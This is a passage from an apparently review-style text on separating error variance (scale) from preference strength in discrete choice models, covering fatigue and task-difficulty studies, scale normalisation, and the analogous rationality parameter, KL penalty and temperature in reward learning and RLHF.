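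On this argument, no pattern of estimates can show whether people differ in scale, taste or both. If only scale appears to vary, μ_n may be absorbing differences in taste that the model can't otherwise represent. If only the weights appear to vary, their correlations may contain differences in scale. If both appear to vary, the product of the two distributions may simply have a shape that fits the data better than either one alone.

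Louviere's separate models for each person don't assume a distribution, so they avoid the problem of shape. But they too estimate only the product of scale and weights.

### Danish route choices

Hess and Rose demonstrated their argument on data from a Danish study in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed only in travel time and cost.

| Distribution of weights | Correlated weights | Random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
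|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | – | No | 2 | −11,378.70 |
| Same for everyone | – | Yes | 3 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal | No | No | 4 | −9,663.57 |
| Normal | No | Yes | 5 | −9,367.48 |
| Normal | Yes | No | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal | Yes | Yes | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal | No | No | 4 | −9,462.84 |
| Lognormal | No | Yes | 5 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal | Yes | No | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Lognormal | Yes | Yes | 6 | −9,323.86 |

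Adding a random scale to ordinary logit raised the log-likelihood by 1,121 for a single extra parameter. The scale factor was probably absorbing differences in how people valued time and money, so the better fit doesn't prove that people differ greatly in scale. The estimated spread was implausibly large, with a person at the 90th percentile about 15,000 times as consistent as one at the 10th. The value of travel time also fell from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner an hour. If people differed only in scale, they would all have the same value of time, and we wouldn't expect allowing for those differences to change it so much.

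Adding a random scale still raised the log-likelihood by about 300 when the weights were normally distributed, whether or not they were correlated. But a normal distribution suits these data badly. In the model with correlated weights and no random scale, the estimates imply that about 37% of people prefer a longer journey and 10% prefer a more expensive one. Multiplying a normal weight by a lognormal scale produces a skewed distribution with longer tails, which could improve the fit even if everyone were equally consistent.

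Hess and Rose then gave the size of each weight a lognormal distribution, which allows only one sign. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a random scale no longer changes the shape of the distribution. The best evidence for their argument is that the log-likelihoods of two five-parameter models in the lognormal rows differ by only 0.25. One model has a random scale and uncorrelated weights, while the other has correlated weights and no random scale.

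Taking logarithms turns the product of scale and taste, θ = μw, into a sum, log θ = log μ + log w. The variance of log μ therefore adds to the variance of each log coefficient and to the covariance between them.

| In logarithms | Random scale, uncorrelated weights | Correlated weights, no random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of time coefficient | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| Variance of cost coefficient | 5.61 | 5.39 |
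| Covariance | 3.44 | 3.28 |

Apart from small simulation errors, the two models describe the same population. Yet an analyst using the first would attribute 95% of the variation in the time coefficient (3.44 of 3.61) to scale, while one using the second would attribute all of it to taste. Adding a random scale to the model with correlated weights uses four parameters to fit three numbers, so many combinations fit equally well. In that model the estimated spread of scale was 0.12 and not significant, compared with a highly significant 1.86 in the model with uncorrelated weights.

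The lognormal model with correlated weights and no random scale also fitted better than any of the normal models, even the one with a random scale and an extra parameter, so choosing a better distribution improved fit more than adding a scale factor to a poor one. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) also found that a model without a scale factor sometimes fitted best. It compared models on ten datasets, and one of them was a mixed logit with no scale factor, whose weights follow a mixture of several normal distributions. By BIC, this mixture model was best in three datasets, G-MNL in four and S-MNL in three.

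### Can correlations identify scale?

The coefficients on two attributes have only one correlation, and a random scale can often reproduce it. A random scale makes a stronger prediction when there are more attributes, because ten coefficients have 45 correlations and G-MNL in its usual form, with uncorrelated η_n, has just one parameter to account for all of them. A defender of the model could argue that if this parameter does account for them, scale is the likely explanation.

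Hess and Train agree that an analyst can test whether scale alone explains the correlations between coefficients. The analyst fits one model with unrestricted correlations and another with only the pattern that scale would produce, keeping the distribution of each coefficient the same in both. If the test doesn't reject the restricted model, the analyst can conclude only that the correlations are compatible with scale as their sole source. There may be too little data to reveal other sources. People who care more than others about every attribute would also produce exactly the same pattern.

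Coefficients are often correlated for reasons other than scale. Hess and Train cite anglers who care more than average about both the number of fish at a site and its beauty. They also imagine a study of energy-saving appliances in which the coefficients for rebates and for cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may respond strongly to any financial incentive, which raises the correlation, while others want a rebate because they dislike borrowing, which lowers it. Differences in scale would also raise it. The 0.3 is the net result, and researchers cannot tell from the choices how much each source contributed.

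G-MNL can also allow η_n to be correlated, but then it is just a mixed logit with an unusual distribution. Hess and Train explain that the scale parameter in such a model captures whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal. Tastes can follow either distribution, so this variation need not come from differences in scale.

They also criticise Fiebig and colleagues for leaving the alternative-specific constants unscaled. Multiplying the constants by scale had often produced enormous estimates of τ, apparently because some people chose the same option every time. Fiebig and colleagues argued that the constants could be left unscaled because people may well disagree about whether an option's unrecorded qualities are good or bad. But a person with smaller errors should respond more consistently to everything in the model, including those qualities. If the constants don't change with μ_n,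 then μ_n isn't the scale of a random utility model. This affects the six experiments with constants, including all three in which S-MNL came out best.

### Scale-adjusted latent classes

A latent class model assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own coefficients, rather than a continuous distribution of coefficients. The analyst estimates these coefficients and the size of each group. In 2005, Magidson and Vermunt proposed a version called the scale-adjusted latent class model, which sorts people by both taste and scale. People in the same taste class share their weights w_m, and people in the same scale class share their scale μ_s. Someone in taste class m and scale class s has coefficients μ_s × w_m.

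Magidson (2018) argues that ordinary latent class models produce too many groups. Analysts usually add classes until BIC stops improving, but BIC often keeps improving because it also reflects minor differences that don't matter for the analyst's purpose. An ordinary model would count two groups with the same priorities but different consistency as two market segments. Adding scale classes could merge them into one.

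Suppose one taste class has weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, the other has 1 and 2, and there are two scale classes with μ = 1 and μ = 0.5. The model then describes four groups:

| | μ = 1 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matters more | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Politeness matters more | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 |

An ordinary latent class model with four classes can have these same coefficients and give every choice the same probability as the scale-adjusted model does. Hess and Train conclude from this kind of equivalence that the scale-adjusted model doesn't separate scale from taste. It requires the coefficients in the second column to be a fixed multiple of those in the first. If that restriction fits, the model describes the data more simply, and Magidson's practical point about having fewer segments still holds. But the people in the second column might be less consistent,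 or they might care half as much about both attributes.

The objection is weaker when the analyst assigns people to scale classes using information other than their choices. Karim, Craig and Poteet (2021), in *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents' Preference Segmentation*, did this in a health insurance survey of single employees in the United States. They identified scale classes from behaviour such as how long people took and what time of day they answered, and related taste classes to social and economic characteristics. Of the four taste classes they found, two were highly sensitive to premiums, one was highly sensitive to the quality of coverage, and one, the "stayers", was sensitive to neither.

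A person who answers hurriedly late at night is plausibly a noisy chooser, so knowing when and how quickly people answered helps. But it separates scale from preference strength only if timing is unrelated to how much people care about insurance, and someone who cares little may also hurry. The stayers are also a difficult case. Those who reliably kept to one option had a taste for it, but any who chose haphazardly could be described equally well by a scale near zero or by a taste class with weights near zero.

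A Dutch study of how people value health states, *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, used several predictors of scale class, including whether people passed a question in which one option was better in every respect. A consistent person who barely cared about the difference could fail this question as often as an erratic person who cared a lot, even though failing it looks like a clear mistake whatever the person's relative weights. The question therefore measures carelessness only if everyone cares about the difference to a similar degree, which is more plausible for severe pain than for small differences between two AI answers.

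### What survives of Louviere's claim

Louviere and his colleagues were right that mixed logit with uncorrelated normal weights is often a poor model. Fiebig and colleagues found that it wasn't the best model in any of their ten experiments. It also tends to exaggerate how much people's trade-offs, the ratios between their weights, differ. When some people have larger weights than others for every attribute, the model treats this as a separate difference in each weight. Analysts need to allow for this shared variation, through either a scale factor or correlated weights.

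The mistake in the claim is attributing this shared variation to error variance. With enough choices from each person, an analyst can estimate how the overall size of people's coefficients differs and, because scale cancels out of ratios of coefficients, how their trade-offs differ. But the choices don't show how much of the difference in size comes from consistency and how much from strength of preference, so the percentages in the table of ten experiments can't be read as shares of variation due to noise.

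For many purposes, failing to separate scale from taste does little harm. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* suggests that ignoring differences in scale affects estimates of willingness to pay and elasticities less than ignoring differences in taste, though it calls for more studies to confirm this. Hess and Train recommend that analysts interested in willingness to pay estimate its distribution directly. In such a model, the cost coefficient can vary between people and includes scale, so analysts don't need to determine how much of that variation is noise.

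### Assumptions that would separate scale from taste

One way to separate the two is to assume, as Allison did for the biochemists, that some attribute matters equally to everyone. Here too, the conclusions depend on which attribute the analyst picks. *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* used a scale-adjusted latent class model in which the cost coefficient is −0.036 in all three taste classes. The coefficient for helping people with cancer is 2.017 in the largest class and 0.645 in the second. If we assume that cost matters equally to both classes, the second cares about a third as much about helping people with cancer. If we assume instead that helping people with cancer matters equally to both, the second class has about a third of the scale and cares about three times as much about cost. Cost is a doubtful choice, since an extra dollar doesn't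 mean the same to rich and poor people.

Hess and Rose mention that scale and taste could be separated mathematically if utility weren't a simple weighted sum, though researchers very rarely use this approach. Suppose theory required one attribute to have weight w and another to have weight w². With scale μ, the estimated coefficients would be a = μw and b = μw², so w = b/a and μ = a²/b. Coefficients of 1 and 0.5 would then mean a weight of 0.5 and a scale of 2. If the true relationship weren't a square, the calculation would still produce a scale, but it would be wrong.

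Hess and Rose put more hope in additional data. An analyst can try to explain scale through measured causes, such as task difficulty, or add a second equation in which the same hidden scale also affects something besides the choices, such as measured engagement with the survey. Hess and Rose warn that such measures may also pick up other differences. If engagement also rises with how much people care about the options, the analyst will mistake some of their preference strength for consistency.

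## Task difficulty, fatigue and learning as causes of error variance

Hess and Rose suggested explaining scale through measured causes, an approach with a long history in choice modelling. The same person may choose more erratically when a question is hard, or lose concentration towards the end of a long survey. An analyst who records each question's difficulty and position in the survey can estimate how much scale changes with them, but not its baseline level.

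### Scale as a function of measured conditions

The usual model is

μ = exp(γ·z)

where z lists measured conditions, such as the number of options or the question's position in the survey, and γ gives the effect of each. The exponential keeps scale positive. If z is the number of questions already answered and γ is −0.02, scale falls by about 2% with each question and is 26% lower at the sixteenth question than at the first. Williams's heterogeneous choice models have the same form, but with the sign of γ reversed because they describe the size of the errors.

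Suppose the coefficients for accuracy and clarity are 1.2 and 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 and 0.45 on hard ones. If the weights are the same on both, the scale on hard questions is half that on easy ones, and γ is ln(0.5), or −0.69. This is the Swait–Louviere comparison with types of question in place of datasets. The formula has no constant term because a constant would multiply every μ by the same number, and dividing the weights by that number would cancel it out.

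The model can be estimated only if the analyst assumes that all questions with the same z have the same scale, μ. If every choice had its own scale, the best-fitting μ would be infinite whenever the weights predicted the choice correctly and zero whenever they didn't, so the fit would depend only on how many choices the weights predicted correctly. Repeating each question many times wouldn't solve the problem, because each pair of answers would supply one log-odds and need its own μ. Any weights that favoured the more popular answer in every pair would then fit perfectly.

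Comparing conditions has an advantage over comparing groups because the same people answer both the easy and the hard questions. If their coefficients all halve between the third question and the thirtieth, it is more plausible that they are tired than that they now care half as much about every attribute.

Strength of preference can itself affect scale. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, describes people as having limited mental effort and using it where choosing well matters most. Someone may think harder about a main course than about which cola to drink with it. In the paper's theory, scale depends on both effort and complexity, but effort is hard to observe, so the statistical model includes only complexity.

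### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

A choice can be hard because there are many options, because the options involve awkward trade-offs, or because they are almost equally good. Swait and Adamowicz combine these in one number, entropy, borrowed from information theory:

H = −Σ Q_j ln Q_j

Here Q_j is the probability that an ordinary logit model with scale 1 would give to option j. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen, 0.33 when one of two options has a probability of 90%, 0.69 when both have 50%, and 1.39 when four options are equally attractive.

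They then set μ = exp(θ_1H + θ_2H²), which lets scale fall and then rise as entropy increases, or the reverse. They expected error variance to be low for easy choices, higher for moderately hard ones, and lower again for the hardest, because those options would be so similar. They fitted the model to ten datasets, four of actual behaviour and six from surveys. The statistic for testing it against ordinary logit has a 5% critical value of 5.99.

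| What people chose | Data | Options | Choices | Test statistic | Error variance as entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt | Market | 3 | 1,641 | 136.6 | Falls |
| Canoeing sites | Market | 5 | 1,723 | 4.2 | No significant effect |
| Commuting in São Paulo | Market | 7 | 2,826 | 34.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Courier firms | Market | 9 | 1,670 | 82.6 | Rises, then falls |
| Apartments | Survey | 3 | 567 | 14.5 | Rises, then falls |
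| Moose-hunting sites | Survey | 3 | 832 | 18.8 | Falls |
| Orange juice | Survey | 4 | 1,120 | 88.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Orange juice bundles | Survey | 4 | 2,909 | 0.5 | No significant effect |
| Campsites, Atlantic | Survey | 6 | 8,463 | 24.2 | Falls |
| Campsites, West | Survey | 6 | 13,955 | 10.3 | Falls |

Scale varied significantly with entropy in eight of the ten datasets, but the size of the effect differed greatly. In the first orange juice survey, the estimates imply that scale nearly quadruples between an entropy of 0.75 and one of 1.25. For the western campsites, scale varies by only about 25% over the whole possible range of entropy.

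Surprisingly, error variance did not rise across the full range of entropy in any of the eight datasets. In four of them it only fell, so people seemed most consistent on the hardest questions. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder as choices become more complex, or that the errors shrink as the options become more alike.

Lapses could produce the same pattern. With two options, entropy depends only on the gap, so a scale that varies with entropy makes the relationship between the gap and the log-odds nonlinear. The earlier rater with μ = 1 and 20% lapses would appear to have a scale of 0.78 at a gap of 1, but only 0.51 at a gap of 4. An analyst who ignored lapses would conclude that this rater was less consistent on easier questions. In the ten datasets, entropy also depends on the number of options, but the gaps still strongly affect it.

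Differences in taste between people could also distort the relationship. The model gives everyone the same weights, and Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that it may attribute some differences in taste to scale. They add that models of taste can also attribute the effects of complexity to taste. Their results are good evidence that ordinary logit misses something related to entropy, but weaker evidence that the missing factor is how consistently people choose.

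### Number of options

Other researchers have used features of the question that don't depend on the estimated weights. In a doctoral thesis reviewing this work, Contu lists only a few studies that made scale a function of several such features at once, including Dellaert and colleagues (1999), Caussade and colleagues (2005), and DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*.

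DeShazo and Fermo varied the number of options from two to seven in one study and from six to nine in another. According to Contu, error variance first fell and then rose as options were added, and was lowest with three. Caussade and colleagues also found a curved relationship in a route-choice survey. Of the five design features they varied, the number of options had the second-largest effect on error variance and the number of questions had the smallest.

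Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied the number of options and the number of questions in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, and Contu reports that both had a curved relationship with scale. However, Arentze and colleagues (2003) found no significant difference between two options and three.

A third option could make choices more consistent if it gives people something they want. Burton and Rigby (2012) let respondents decide whether to see three, four or six options, and those who asked for four or six generally had lower error variance. But people who are comfortable with the task may be the ones who ask for more options, so this doesn't show that more options would help everyone.

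*Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* describes a survey that asked people after every choice how difficult it was. These ratings seem a more direct measure of difficulty than the number of options, but a pair can feel difficult because the person only slightly prefers one option. If an analyst used the ratings to explain scale, weak preference would again be confused with noise.

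### Learning and fatigue

Learning should raise scale because, as people get used to the format and work out what they want, they make fewer mistakes and the recorded attributes explain more of their choices. Fatigue and boredom lower scale because people pay less attention. The two effects can hide each other. Suppose scale rises steadily from 1 to 1.4 over the first eight questions of a survey and falls back to 1 over the next eight. The two halves have the same average scale, and a straight line fitted to all sixteen questions would be flat.

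The standard reference for fatigue is Bradley and Daly's 1994 paper, which also explained how to estimate relative scale. In one of its surveys, people answered an average of thirteen two-option questions, with a maximum of sixteen, and scale fell significantly as they went on. Bradley and Daly attributed the fall to fatigue, and other researchers have often cited this result as a reason to keep surveys short.

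Daly later helped to re-examine fatigue in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which used five surveys from several countries, divided into nine samples. Each person answered between eight and sixteen questions in a random order. The random order matters because if everyone sees the same questions in the same order, the effect of a hard question near the end can be mistaken for fatigue. Hess and colleagues doubt that all earlier studies randomised the order.

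One analysis of nine samples gave each position in the survey its own scale, with the first fixed at 1. In basic logit models, this significantly improved the fit in six of the samples. But scale showed no general decline in any of them, and in several it tended to rise. In the third sample from a study of toll roads in Atlanta, for example, it increased mainly after the fourth question. Allowing for these changes had essentially no effect on estimated willingness to pay, as one would expect if the changes affect all the coefficients alike.

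Other results point in several directions:

- Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, compared people who answered questions about internet services online and by post. Hess and colleagues report that the quality of answers declined only among the online respondents.
- Caussade and colleagues found that scale rose for the first nine or ten questions and then fell. Hu (2006) found the same pattern, with the turning point after six.
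- Bateman and colleagues (2008) asked sixteen questions and got the most reliable answers to the last one and the least reliable in the middle.
- Bech and colleagues found slightly more error among people given seventeen questions than among people given five, but less among people given nine.

*Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. According to Contu, respondents in a 2012 version of the study each answered 26 questions in a random order, and the results showed learning, though scale became significantly higher than at the start only after the tenth question. If most people tired within a dozen questions, the effect should have been visible in those results.

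The choice of model may explain some of the conflict. Arentze and colleagues gave people the same eight questions twice and found no change in scale between the two rounds. Carlsson and colleagues (2012) made the same comparison, but used a model that allowed preferences to differ between people, and found a learning effect. However, people in both studies may have noticed that the questions were repeating and remembered their earlier answers.

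Averages can also conceal differences between people. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) studied a survey about protecting rare fish in and around Lough Melvin in Ireland. They divided the questions into early, middle and late phases and used hidden classes to let weights and scale change between phases for some respondents but not others. Both were stable for about two-thirds of respondents. The most common pattern among the rest was learning early on and fatigue towards the end. They inferred these classes from the choices alone, so the split between changing weights and changing scale depends on the form of the model.

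Fatigue does appear when surveys are demanding enough. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) summarises three 32-question studies that looked for fatigue using self-reports, trap questions and model fit. The researchers found fatigue but concluded that its practical implications were limited. Contu likewise concludes that where the number of questions affects error variance or willingness to pay, the effect doesn't seem substantial.

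These results may not apply to people who compare AI answers. The surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed described each option by two to six attributes, whereas a rater may have to read two long texts before choosing. Raters could tire much sooner, and studies of short tables of times and prices can't show when.

### When conditions change the weights

People faced with a complicated question may simplify it, for instance by ignoring some attributes. Others put off deciding or stick with what they have. These responses change the weights or the constants, and the models described so far will misdescribe them because they allow difficulty and position to change only the amount of noise.

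In the Danish route-choice data in *Not bored yet*, estimated scale dropped sharply between the first question and the second among the 1,725 people who weren't commuting. It dropped because an initial preference for the route on the left faded quickly. On the first question, an unusually large share picked that route, and travel time had no significant effect on their choices. Their answers were therefore easy to predict, but for a reason unrelated to the merits of the routes. The drop in scale could be misread as people becoming much less consistent after a single question.

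An analyst can detect such changes with the first stage of the Swait–Louviere test, comparing conditions instead of datasets. Suppose three attributes have coefficients of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5 on easy questions.

| Attribute | Easy questions | Hard, more noise | Hard, everyone ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Clarity | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Length | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |

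More noise shrinks all three coefficients by the same factor, here 0.6. Ignoring length sets the length coefficient to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. With T conditions and K coefficients, letting only the scale vary between conditions imposes (T − 1)(K − 1) more restrictions than fitting each condition separately. The Danish survey had eight questions and a model with three coefficients, so the test of these restrictions has 7 × 2 = 14 degrees of freedom.

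Hess and colleagues applied this test to each position in their surveys and found that, in at least seven of the nine samples, the weights changed by more than scale could explain. People tended to rely less on an option's label or place on the screen as the survey went on. In some samples they also became more sensitive to cost or time. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering their preferences. The basic logit version of the test treats each person's answers as independent of one another, so it may overstate the statistical significance of the changes.

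The comparison can still miss people who simplify in different ways. If each person ignores each attribute with a probability of 40% on hard questions, independently of everyone else, the average weights are 0.72, 0.54 and −0.30, the same as with extra noise. To tell the difference, the analyst needs enough choices from each person to see whether some respond to length as strongly as before while others ignore it.

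### Which condition has a scale of 1

Models with a scale function still need a baseline, such as the first question, the easiest questions or one group of respondents, so the warning from Davis and colleagues about arbitrary normalisation applies to these models too.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, the working-paper version of their study, simulated two groups of 5,000 people. Group A cared about four attributes. Group B cared about only the last two and made larger errors. A model with common weights and a free relative scale gave these results:

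| | A has scale 1 | B has scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of A | 1 | 3.16 |
| Scale of B | 0.32 | 1 |
| First attribute | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Second attribute | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Third attribute | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Fourth attribute | −0.41 | −0.13 |
| Log-likelihood | −10,929.05 | −10,929.05 |

The two columns describe the same model, since multiplying the first by 0.32 gives the second. But all four coefficients are statistically significant when A is the baseline, and only the last two are significant when B is. An analyst who reported the first column might write that all four attributes matter and that group B is merely less consistent.

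The significance changes because a coefficient for B is the product of two estimates, a weight and a relative scale, and includes the uncertainty in both. If the relative scale were known exactly, each coefficient and its standard error would shrink by the same proportion and significance would stay the same. In simulations by Davis and colleagues, the precision of the model's scale estimate mattered, and the size of the scale factor made no difference.

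The paper's claim that the second column makes it apparent that B places no value on the first two attributes is too strong. It is true in the simulation, but an insignificant coefficient of 0.04 doesn't establish it. The model requires the two groups' weights to be proportional, so an attribute that matters to A must also matter to B. The test for common weights gave a statistic of only 0.02 and failed to detect that the groups had different preferences. Dropping the first attribute and comparing log-likelihoods would give the same result whichever group was the baseline, but it would test only whether the attribute matters to the two groups together.

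Random answers are especially likely to pass the test for common weights, because any weights are compatible with random answers if the scale is close enough to zero. In a survey on compensating for damage to marine wildlife, Davis and colleagues separated 68 respondents who seemed to have chosen at random from the other 250. The test didn't reject common weights for the two groups (p = 0.08), and the random group's estimated scale was about 0.00000002. Similarly, if people stopped reading towards the end of a survey, the model could estimate unchanged preferences and a very low scale, although their last answers would contain no information about what they preferred.

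The problem also arises when one person does two kinds of task. In another of their examples, 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important of several reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. The joint model estimated the scale for "least important" choices at 0.37 of that for "most important" choices. It gave one reason a coefficient of 0.62 for "most important" choices and 0.23 for "least important" choices, both highly significant. But when the researchers analysed the "least important" choices alone, that reason's coefficient was −0.16 and not significant, so the 0.23 came mainly from the "most important" choices.

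Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the scale and the rescaled coefficients for every group or condition. They reviewed 15 papers that used scale-adjusted latent class models, and none discussed how a different baseline might change the conclusions. When they rescaled the results of three of these papers, the interpretation changed only slightly, because those papers had estimated scale precisely. Rescaled coefficients still assume common weights, so researchers should also report the separate estimates for each condition.

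## The rationality parameter in reward learning

Choice modellers usually fix scale by convention. Researchers in reward learning often have to choose a value for it, because it determines how much weight their system gives each answer. Reward learning tries to infer from people's behaviour the reward function they want a robot or AI model to pursue, since writing one by hand is hard. Early methods assumed that people always chose the best option available. The field soon adopted the logit formula to allow for people's mistakes.

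### The logit formula under another name

In reward learning, a "noisily rational" person follows the logit formula with reward r in place of utility, so the probability of picking option c is proportional to e^(μ·r(c)). Papers in this field usually write β for μ and call it the rationality parameter. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys how researchers have used the formula. Two early papers used it to learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) calculated how probable each possible reward function was, given what the person did, while Ziebart and colleagues (2008) looked for the single reward function that fitted best.

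Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula differently from economists. They imagine a person whose choices fall short of the best option by an average amount ε. The logit formula gives the most random way of choosing with that average shortfall, and a larger ε means a lower μ. In this derivation, μ still depends on the unit of reward. If every reward doubles, ε doubles too, and μ halves.

The formula covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice, such as switching a robot off. The person could have left it running, so the system can treat the act as a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on as planned. When a system learns from several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities together and give each kind its own μ. Choice modellers would recognise this as the pooled model for survey and market data.

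### Two other parameters that look like it

The letter β has a second use in the training of language models. Developers who train a model to earn a high learned reward also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the movement by the KL divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write τ for the strength of this penalty and show that the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

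π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

where π_ref is the starting model. They then rename τ as β when they turn to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. There β multiplies a difference inside the logistic function, exactly where the rationality parameter would go. Sampling temperature is a third quantity with a similar formula. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature divides the scores before the software turns them into probabilities.

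| Parameter | What it describes | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter (β, here μ) | How consistently a person picks the option with the higher reward | The person makes fewer mistakes |
| KL penalty (β or τ) | How strongly training holds a model to its starting point | The model changes less |
| Sampling temperature (T) | How randomly a trained model picks its next word | The text varies more |

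Developers choose the KL penalty and the temperature, whereas the rationality parameter describes people. But the raters' consistency changes the effect of a given penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, the raters' preference for A over B has a strength of 1, and the KL penalty τ is 0.5. If the raters' rationality parameter μ is 1, the fitted reward gap is also 1, and the trained model gives A rather than B with odds of e², or 88.1% of the time. If μ is 0.5, the fitted gap is 0.5, and the model gives A only 73.1% of the time. Doubling the penalty while keeping μ at 1 would have the same effect.

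### Three ways to fix the parameter

As with utility, one person's comparisons can't determine the rationality parameter μ if rewards can be any size. To estimate μ, researchers use a known reward, limit the size of rewards, or assume a prior.

Researchers calibrate μ using a known reward. They tell a person how many points each outcome is worth, ask for answers that follow those points, and find the μ that best fits the answers. If one path is worth 2 points more than another and the person picks it 73.1% of the time, then μ × 2 = 1 and μ is 0.5. This value applies to the person's own preferences only if they make errors of the same size when judging what they want as when following a score sheet. The errors could differ because someone might follow a score sheet carefully and still be unsure what they want.

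*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores texts on 16 to 29 measures of quality, depending on the task, and infers the weight w of each measure from a user's pairwise choices. To limit the size of rewards, the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Suppose a user's choices give products μw, where μ is the rationality parameter, of 1.2 for accuracy, 0.6 for clarity and 0.2 for politeness. These add up to 2, so μ is 2 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second user with products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the same weights but a μ of 1. That user may be less consistent, or may care half as much about all three measures. Requiring the weights to sum to one makes the difference a matter of consistency by definition, just as setting μ to 1 for everyone would make it a matter of preference strength.

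The constraint works only if the comparisons are varied enough. If accuracy and clarity always differed by the same amount within a pair, we could estimate the sum of their weights from the choices, but not each weight separately. Shen and colleagues also rescale each pair so that its largest difference on any measure has size 1. A pair of nearly identical answers then counts as much as a pair of very different ones, so their μ multiplies a rescaled gap rather than the original one.

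The users were language models playing a role. With 100 comparisons per user, the personalised models beat a model with equal weights in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. These results don't show that the method separates consistency from preference strength, because a personalised model needs only the relative weights. The researchers checked their uncertainty estimates for the product μw. In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, the 90% intervals for μw contained the true value 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25.

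A prior describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the choices. Shen and colleagues use a prior for μ that is centred on 0.5 and puts 95% of its probability between about 0.07 and 3.5. Because their weights must sum to one, enough varied data would outweigh this prior. Without such a constraint, the choices determine only the product of μ and the gap, so the prior always affects the estimate of each. For example, suppose the choices show that μ × gap = 4, but the analyst expected both factors to be around 1. If the analyst used a normal prior on the logarithm of each factor and was equally unsure of both, the best estimates are a μ of 2 and a gap of 2. If the prior variance for log μ was a quarter of that for the log of the gap, the estimates are about 1.3 and 3.0. More comparisons wouldn't change the estimates in either case.

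### Calibration in a gridworld

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much calibrating the rationality parameter helps. They note that earlier researchers had mostly left the parameter out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

In their simulations, an agent moves across a 10-by-10 grid towards a goal in the corner. Every other square has one of four colours, and a reward function assigns a value to each colour. A simulated person can give three kinds of feedback: a demonstration of a good path, a comparison of two paths, or a stop signal that marks where the agent should halt on a planned path. The researchers fitted μ for each kind of feedback from four known reward functions, using five answers for each function. They then used five more answers to infer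 an unknown reward function. They measured success by regret, which is 0 if the agent does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

The fitted values of μ were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and regret was about as low as when the system was given the true value. Assuming a μ of 1 led to much higher regret when the simulated person's choices were very noisy.

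Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which the logit formula doesn't describe. Fitting μ still helped with people who cared too little about the future and people who attended only to the most intense moments. For people with both biases, regret averaged 0.37 with a μ of 1, 0.11 with a fitted μ, and 0.05 when the system had a perfect model of the biases. With a fitted μ, the system treated the effects of bias as extra noise, so it relied less on misleading answers.

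Calibration didn't help with people who overestimated or underestimated their chances of a good outcome. Their best-fitting μ varied between reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards transferred poorly to unknown ones. For extremely short-sighted people, the fitted μ hardly varied, but that wasn't enough because nearly every reward function explained their behaviour equally well.

The researchers then ran a study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. To infer each reward function, the researchers fitted μ on the other four.

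Fitting μ significantly improved on the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they weren't fully independent and these p-values may be too small. Participants also followed a given score throughout, so the study didn't test whether a fitted μ carries over to people's own preferences.

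### Why overestimating does more harm

In the simulations, assuming too high a μ raised regret much more than assuming too low a μ. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers who can't estimate the parameter well to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a best-fitting one whatever μ the system assumes.
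2. The higher the assumed μ, the more confident the system becomes in its conclusions.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the true reward function gives to that choice falls exponentially as the assumed μ rises.

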